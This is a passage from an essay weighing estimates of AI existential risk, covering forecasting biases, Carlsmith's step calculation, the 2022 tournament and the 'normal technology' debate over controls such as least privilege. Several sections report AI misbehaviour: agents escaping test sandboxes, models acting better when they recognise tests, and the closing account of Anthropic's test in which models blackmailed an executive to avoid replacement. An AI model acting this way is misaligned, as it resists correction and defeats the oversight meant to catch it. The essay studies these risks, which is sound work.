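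People also tend to judge a danger more likely when they estimate its parts separately. In a study Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes came to 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths. For unnatural causes, adding separate estimates raised the total from 32% to 53%.

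More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so listing the causes made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. Asking separately about cyberattacks, engineered viruses and AI takeover will probably produce a larger total than asking about "AI catastrophe", but the larger total could be more accurate.

Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios can inflate even experts' probability estimates. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he had experts consider scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, including some in which Quebec broke away. Only one of the possible futures could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise they added up to more. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers Tetlock called foxes, who were usually the better forecasters. They could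 see how each scenario might come true, and raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

This error leads a person who reads only takeover stories to overestimate the risk of takeover. They can correct it by working through good futures and uneventful ones just as carefully, then assigning all the outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%.

### Tests on AI risk

Kestin and Soares (2026) came closer to the AI question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book, then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Questions from the audience followed. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

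Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest kept them the same. Those who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and started out at around 50%, and there was no control group. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. More importantly, the event consisted of arguments and replies, so it can't show the effect of a scenario. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read a takeover story, a plain argument of the same length, a story that ends well or nothing at all, and ask them all the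 same question. Even a clear rise after the takeover story wouldn't show whether readers had underestimated the risk before reading it.

The way a question is asked can change people's estimates far more than a story did in any of these experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

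A percentage scale pulls people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and an example about lightning pulls them towards tiny ones, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower answer as what respondents really believed. Most of them probably had no settled number in mind. One of the institute's staff guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, because most of the experts had already thought about the question and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. But even a much weaker effect would greatly change an estimate of 3%.

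### Multiplying the steps

An obvious way to avoid the conjunction fallacy is to split the story into steps, estimate each step's probability and multiply the results. Carlsmith did this for a catastrophe by 2070 in his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated six probabilities, each on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding ten percentage points to each of the first five.

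| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, with very costly results | 65% | 75% |
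| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% (unchanged) |
| **All six steps** | **5.1%** | **12.0%** |

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps in Carlsmith's calculation more than doubles his 5% total, while subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these. The calculation is useful for showing where two people disagree, but the 5% is no more reliable than the judgments that went into it. Carlsmith later raised his total to roughly 10%. He doesn't seem to have published which steps he changed, according to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest.

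Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this usually come out too low. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and his best-known example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the American election analyst. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages Trump would have to survive and assumed a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

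A single win doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky objects to the method. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should go up. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. At the start, his chance at each stage is 50%. But once he has passed the first, he is probably strong, and his chance at the second is 82%. His chance of passing all six is about 27%, seventeen times the 1.6% given by multiplying six 50% chances together.

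Yudkowsky adds that almost any prediction looks improbable if people split it into enough steps, because they hesitate to call any step 98% likely. They also forget that the outcome may happen without some of those steps.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they avoid the first mistake if he managed to imagine that each earlier step had really happened, which is hard to do. If engineers had found it very difficult to make safe systems, and companies had deployed unsafe ones anyway with terrible results, that would reveal a lot about how well people handle AI. His 40% for the fifth step should already account for this, but readers can't tell whether it does.

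*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives some idea of how much splitting the risk into steps changes the estimate. It surveyed 42 people concerned with AI risk, asking them about six steps similar to Carlsmith's and also directly for the chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if someone invented AGI. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the averages for the six steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

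Splitting the question therefore lowered the result by about a fifth, or a quarter among the experts. The survey can't show whether the direct answers were too high or the multiplied ones too low. In this small group of volunteers, the method mattered much less than who was asked.

The essay also argues on statistical grounds that estimates of AI risk are too high. Nobody knows the true probability of each step, and a single low probability is enough to make the product of them all low. After modeling this uncertainty, the author gives a best estimate of about 1.6% and thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

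A simpler case shows what is right and wrong with this argument. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The chance of disaster is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, depending on the true values. Three of these four figures are below 10%, but their average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. A person who has to act before learning which case is real should use the 25%, because disaster would follow in about a quarter of such situations. Low-risk cases can therefore outnumber high-risk ones without making the average an overestimate. The argument does support the essay's recommendation to spend more effort finding out which kind of world we live in.

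### Many routes

Carlsmith's calculation covers only AI systems that seek power. People might also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, or give it control of something that then fails. Small risks from separate routes add up. If five independent routes each had a 2% chance of leading to disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. Showing that every published takeover story is improbable therefore doesn't show that the total risk is small.

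Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios lead people to underestimate dangers that can arise in many ways, each of them unlikely. A plan's success makes a good story because each step is likely, whereas the many unlikely ways it could fail are harder to narrate. They accepted scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination or show that something could happen, but warned against using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

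Sceptics can use the same observation, because a machine's takeover is itself a plan that a human defender or a broken supply chain might stop at many points, as Richards and colleagues argue. Whether multiplying the chances of each step gives a low estimate of the risk depends on which outcome one splits into steps. If a catastrophe needs six things to go wrong and each has an 80% chance, the catastrophe has a 26% chance of happening. Using the same numbers for six things that must go right for survival gives a 26% chance of survival, and so a 74% chance of catastrophe. Someone who has done one calculation should also do the other, because the chances of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%.

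### The 2022 tournament

The earlier figures of 3% and 0.38% are medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Individual estimates varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

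By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI. Three of the four AI questions were about standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

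| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost more than either group had forecast, and the experts' forecast was the lower of the two. The experts expected more from the technology in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate.

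The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero.

This makes it hard to settle the matter by picking the better forecasters. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold medal years too late, but they could still be right about extinction and about people keeping control of AI. The date of a mathematics result makes little difference to what happens by 2100 if powerful AI arrives well before then anyway. The poor record does count against low estimates of the risk that depended on slow progress. The superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists,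 and the experts gave 9%.

Two other findings offer the critics more support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted one another's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The organizers used this skill as a substitute for accuracy on questions that won't have an answer for decades. It is a sign of careful listening, but it isn't knowledge of what AI will do, and if the whole group shared a mistake, the best predictor of the group would share it too.

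*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong.

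That describes well how an inflated estimate could survive, but the pattern also has a less damning explanation. Someone who thinks present systems are fairly harmless and superintelligence is deadly will make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. Hubinger holds a view like this. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to explain away, although it is a mistake about people rather than machines.

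Four months of discussion, with payments for persuasive arguments, hardly changed either side's views. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Much of the disagreement turned out to come from general views of how the world works. The worried group's estimate is more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate, so it is far too high if the sceptics are right, but the sceptics' estimate is far too low if the worried group is right.

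Before the tournament began, its organizers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are badly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. After the tournament, Karger said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the estimates might be too high or too low.

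### Two imaginary forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger and still have an excellent record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.

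F is the better forecaster, but the scores may take a long time to show it. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, on this score, F and G would each need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of being ahead. On the Brier score, which uses squared errors, they calculate that each would need about a trillion.

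These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. If G happens to get the easier set, G's luck hides F's advantage. Tournaments avoid this by giving everyone the same questions. F and G then score the same on every event with a probability of 1% or more, so luck on those events doesn't affect the comparison.

The calculation for shared questions is short. Call G's floor ε, so that ε is 0.01. Averaged over all the questions, F gains about ε²/4 per question on the logarithmic score, and the variance of the difference between them is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average gain has to be 1.645 times its standard error, so the number of questions N is roughly:

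N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11 / ε²

With ε at 0.01, this comes to about 110,000 questions, roughly a thousandth of the number in the essay. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score, compared with a trillion in the essay. Only one question in a hundred would concern an event with a probability below 1%, so a contest made up entirely of such events would need about 1,100 questions. The figures are approximate, partly because only five or six of those rare events would happen.

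Exaggerated forecasts of rare events can be detected if there are enough of them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters. If the forecasts are right, the chance that none of the disasters happens is about 5%. If none did happen, that would be a good reason to think the forecaster's estimates were too high.

Correcting the arithmetic does little to make estimates of extinction risk more credible, however. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, far fewer than 1,100, and most of them weren't about rare events. Even a longer record on other subjects would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI catastrophe, which has no clear reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown such skill, but that is because of the subject rather than the scoring rule.

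They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, since someone who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk would do best, they say, to choose a number near the top of the range. They add in a footnote that the score rewards the average of the range. If someone is torn equally between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the average is about 0.5%, which is near the top. That is the correct probability for someone this unsure, for the same reason that 25% was correct in the two-step case.

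Molly Hickman, who helped analyze the tournament's data and later worked at Metaculus, replied to the essay in 2024. She thinks probabilities are useful even for unique events, because everyone makes claims about the future and those claims are vague without numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk negligible, readers can't tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Her best example is the war in Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. She sees changing estimates as a strength because they show how people respond to news. The example is only partly comparable to AI risk, because forecasters could learn from many past invasions and found out the answer within weeks.

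Hickman also wants to track who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run and trust them less about the long run. The tournament's results, which came out after her reply, give little support to this approach so far.

Hickman is more convincing when she argues that putting numbers on beliefs can expose flaws in a person's reasoning. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Hickman calls that a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold one. The beliefs are also inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The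 contradiction is easy to find once the numbers are written down, but someone who had only called the risk negligible would not have noticed it.

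## Whether rising capability means rising danger

A chart of AI capability shows dates and test results, but it doesn't show harm. Someone can accept that models will soon complete tasks that take people weeks and still have no idea how dangerous they will be, because a model that can do weeks of programming could write tax software or attack a power station. To get from the curve to a risk estimate, people have to add at least four premises:

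1. Models that do well on tests also do well at real work.
2. People give them access to important systems and the authority to act.
3. The models pursue goals that nobody intended, or someone uses them to do harm.
4. The defenses fail.

The last premise alone can make a large difference. Suppose 100 groups a year have the skill to attack hospital computers and 6% of them succeed, for a total of six successful attacks. AI then gives the same skill to another 200 groups. If the hospitals change nothing, 18 attacks will succeed. If they use the same AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, and only 2% of attackers get through, there will still be six successful attacks, even though AI capability has risen by the same amount.

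Scenarios usually supply the premises that connect rising capability to danger. In *AI 2027*, for instance, a company hands more and more of its research to AI systems, whose goals turn out to be wrong, and the people in charge don't stop them in time. Anyone who says the trend in capability alone justifies concern is therefore relying on something else too, often a scenario they haven't spelled out. These premises can be stated without characters or dates, as in "Companies will give AI more authority because their competitors do." People can compare that general claim with the history of other industries. But it is about what people will do with the technology, so measuring the technology can't confirm it.

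### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticized the use of extinction probabilities, think these premises are much weaker than they look. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both changed society over decades and people remained in control of them. They expect the same of AI, even though they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

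"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between AI methods, the applications developers build with them, and people's adoption of those applications. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan used programming as an example. Large language models are the method and an AI code editor is the application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and much later people might come to expect software tailored to each user.

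Methods can improve within months, but applications take longer where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but they needed more than two decades because they couldn't let the cars learn by crashing.

Good test results may not carry over to real use. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the test data its predictions could partly reflect a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

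Adoption can be slower still. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently, and its benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

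These figures are old, and the comparison with factories may be too pessimistic about software that anyone can open in a browser. But the argument doesn't depend on AI models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had adopted their view after the underwhelming release of GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. They think economic effects would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so neither faster nor slower progress in capabilities would settle whether they are right.

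The word "normal" still causes confusion. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions that someone like Apple's Tim Cook now makes. That would be a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution, which replaced muscle power but left people to do the thinking.

### Capability and power

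Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who fear superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they think people's power comes mainly from shared knowledge and tools, and that an AI system also needs more than ability to be powerful. A model that knew everything about banking but couldn't log in to a bank's systems would be capable but not powerful.

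Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rising capability leads to a loss of control only if capable systems also gain power. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep such systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that the systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in that method and would rather limit the systems' power.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that capability tends to bring power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they hire clever people, such as physicists. An AI system could also hire people and other AI systems, which would make power easier to acquire. Somebody would still have to let the system have money or an account in its name.

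The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They accept that computers are far better at chess, but they attribute this mostly to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. In other tasks, they believe people often perform close to the best possible level because chance limits how well anyone can do. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

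oliviahelens objects that the comparison is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team that uses it. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" teams of one person and one computer. He went on arguing until at least 2017 that they could beat the best computer playing alone. According to oliviahelens, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. If the same happened in other work, people could remain part of every team without being able to tell when they should overrule the machine.

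Chess may be unusual, but the blogger's other example, predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to explain by speed. Scientists were stuck at an accuracy of about 40%, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The scientists had mistaken a human limit for a natural one, or at least had no way of knowing which it was.

The prediction about forecasting could fail soon. oliviahelens cites an estimate by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI models have overtaken the median member of the public and will match superforecasters by mid-2027. On persuasion, the blogger cites a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human opponent in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about the other person. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection to an earlier test, in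 which the most anyone lost was a £20 bonus that went to charity. The blogger also mentions suicides and an attempted assassination that people have linked to chatbots. These cases involve real harm, but they don't show that AI is better than people at persuading someone to harm themselves or others.

### Ordinary kinds of control

If AI systems do not become much more capable than people using AI, controlling them looks like a familiar engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that people must either trust a system completely or approve everything it does. Approving every action takes so long that people start agreeing automatically or lose to a less careful competitor.

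They prefer methods that engineers already use on other machines and software. Auditors can check a system before its release and periodically afterwards. Circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access it needs for its job. Designers can also make its actions reversible. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills, with a limit of $500 a day that the agent can't change. Even if the agent has terrible goals, the company can lose no more than that each day before somebody checks the accounts.

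Limits on an AI agent weaken the link between misalignment and catastrophe, because a company can impose them without knowing the agent's goals. But this works only if the limits hold, and AI agents broke out of supposedly secure test environments several times in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a cautious reputation, leads the industry in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that companies in other industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until governments intervened. They expect regulation to work for AI as well, one industry at a time.

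But customers and regulators can see car crashes and punish the company responsible. A hidden flaw may do its developer no harm until it causes a disaster, and most of the harm might then fall on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company could be so large that its collapse would be little consolation. They treat this mainly as a reason to stop any single company or system from becoming so important.

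Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely and the Pentagon asked Anthropic for access to its best model for "all lawful purposes", potentially including autonomous weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The Pentagon's request shows how quickly a powerful customer may want to move, though it doesn't show that anyone skipped those checks. Even if the checks were carried out, they might not expose a scheming AI.

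### How much of a test score reaches the world

The best evidence against a direct link between AI's capability and its effects comes from work whose finished products can be counted, such as programming. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Besides writing the code, someone has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and those steps evidently didn't speed up nearly as much.

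A rise of 30% is still substantial. The study is also better evidence about useful software than about harmful software, because a program written to break into one company doesn't need to be popular.

Data for the whole economy also look fairly normal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted in May that American unemployment was under 5% and economic growth was average, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Many people had expected AI to replace radiologists, but their numbers and wages were still rising. Thompson takes seriously the possibility that self-improving AI will end this pattern, and past growth figures can't rule that out.

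The most direct test of whether AI helps people do something dangerous comes from biology. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and co-authors had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, either with or without AI models from mid-2025. Models of that period did well on written biology tests, but only 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

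These percentages amount to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have made success much less likely or nearly tripled the rate. The result is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they made no difference. It also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who already have the practical skills, or to the stronger models released since. oliviahelens asserts that leading models already help people design and make pathogens, but cites no laboratory evidence.

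Demonstrations by AI companies also need checking. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. Kapoor and Narayanan still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to study more long, realistic projects like this one, because ordinary benchmarks can't measure how agents perform on them.

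### Attackers don't have to wait

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the many readers who took the essay to mean that slow adoption protects society from every danger of AI. Slow adoption is why they expect jobs to change gradually, but it doesn't hold back criminals, who can use a new model on the day of its release without reorganizing a company first. In their view, whether misuse becomes more dangerous depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover from them.

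In cybersecurity, greater capability leads fairly directly to greater danger, because an attacker can do nearly everything on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a simulated network attack in which a model has to complete a series of steps without help. In April 2026, a model completed the whole series for the first time. This is stronger evidence of danger than a score on separate exercises, because a real intruder also has to link one step to the next.

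But success in a simulation doesn't show how often a model would succeed against a network whose staff notice the intrusion and respond. It also doesn't show who will have the model or how defenders will use their own models. The result supports the first of the four premises for one kind of harm, and the other three still need separate evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously hopeful about defense because software has for years been better than people at finding security flaws. Programs called fuzzers feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into other software to see what breaks. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but defenders have benefited more because they have better access to the systems they are testing. Security was much worse in the early years of the internet, when at one point 15-year-olds could bring down some of the largest shopping sites and search engines.

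The comparison with fuzzers is only partly helpful, because a fuzzer finds a flaw but an attacker still needs the skill to exploit it. A model that carries out the whole attack could replace that skill too. Defenders also have to install a fix everywhere before they are safe, which a large technology company can do much faster than a small hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

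They reason similarly about biological weapons. Besides information, an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. The trial of novices fits this view. Governments can make the later steps harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, whether or not AI gave the attacker the idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping the most capable models out of attackers' hands would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Restricting downloadable models too would require governments to license models and control what researchers may publish. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that strict controls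 would probably fail and would also damage freedom. She accepts most of the argument that misuse could become catastrophic, so someone can prefer resilience to restrictions without thinking the danger is small.

Much therefore depends on whether governments strengthen society's defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on this underwhelming and say that even measures both sides support have not led to concrete federal action. Their reassurance is conditional, like the warnings they criticize. AI may remain a normal technology if institutions do the necessary work, but the capability curve can't show whether they will.

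### The case that AI is abnormal

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without solving alignment. It also rejects the idea that governments can give speculative risks a low priority or wait to prepare for a danger until it is close.

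According to the project, people adopt AI without waiting for institutions. A hospital may take years to approve an AI tool, but its patients already ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. This is a good objection to measuring how fast AI spreads by its use in hospitals and insurers. It matters less for an AI takeover, which would presumably require control over something more important than patients' conversations with a chatbot.

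The AI Futures Project also expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, until it becomes so capable that today's arguments about what it can't do no longer apply. If so, the history of electric factories is a poor guide, because electricity could not improve itself. But this reply depends on the self-improvement forecast, which needs its own support.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a picture of the future, in which AI is far more advanced than it is now and more and more people have jobs supervising it. They call this their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. It is a hypothetical scenario by the definition used here. It is less vivid than *AI 2027* because it has fewer dates and no villains, but that doesn't make it more probable, and its steps deserve the same scrutiny.

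The argument over "speculative" risk is partly about what kind of uncertainty people face. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, and better measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, since it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, consider catastrophic misalignment closer to the asteroid, since the true risk might be zero and research could discover this. But oliviahelens thinks it is more like nuclear war, because it depends on billions of choices about how people use AI.

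Each is right about a different premise. Researchers might establish whether a given training method produces systems that scheme, but no experiment on a model can predict whether companies will decide to deploy such systems anyway. The possibility that a risk is zero doesn't justify ignoring it in the meantime. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4 closely while its chance of impact was 2%, even though it was always likely to miss.

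People who expect AI to be normal and people who expect it to be catastrophic agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that safety therefore can't depend on training alone. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems by itself, that independent auditors should examine developers, and that nobody should allow AI to improve itself without monitoring. Both camps would therefore be alarmed if a company gave an unaudited system control of a power grid, which makes an AI's access to critical systems a better warning sign than another rise in its test scores.

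### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is the closest thing to an official assessment of the science. It appeared in February, before most of the year's advances. It judged that AI systems then lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control, though they were getting better at relevant ones such as working independently. It found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and it gave no probability of its own.

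The four premises make the disagreement easier to understand. Two experts can read the same test results and still differ about how much authority companies will give AI, whether training will produce hidden goals, or whether monitoring would catch them. Better capability measurements would not resolve most of that disagreement.

The report also warns that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Safety tests could instead understate dangerous behavior, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use.

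## Whether the failures described in scenarios have appeared

Stories about an AI takeover end in disaster, but they also describe smaller failures along the way. If the stories are broadly right, some of those failures should appear long before any disaster, so people can treat them as predictions and check them. The main predictions are that AI systems will:

- satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, like the paperclip machine
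- deceive the people who oversee them
- act outside the limits people have set
- resist attempts to shut them down
- gather power and resources
- improve themselves without human help

A prediction that comes true supports the scenarios only if people who reject them expected something else. Developers already knew about agents like the one that drove in circles to collect points, so more such cases add little evidence. Deception that nobody asked for would be more informative, and Steinhardt was already recommending in 2022 that researchers look for signs of it.

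### An invented office

Researchers have looked for these failures mostly by placing models in invented situations and observing how they behave. The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Sixteen models from several companies each played Alex, an AI system that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, and that a new executive, Kyle, would replace Alex later that day with a system that had the opposite aims. The emails also showed that Kyle was having an affair.

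The models were not told to blackmail Kyle, but the emails made blackmail look like the only way to stop the replacement, because colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and the rest of the board could not be reached. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes one of the researchers as saying that getting models to blackmail "wasn't trivial" and required more and more detail.

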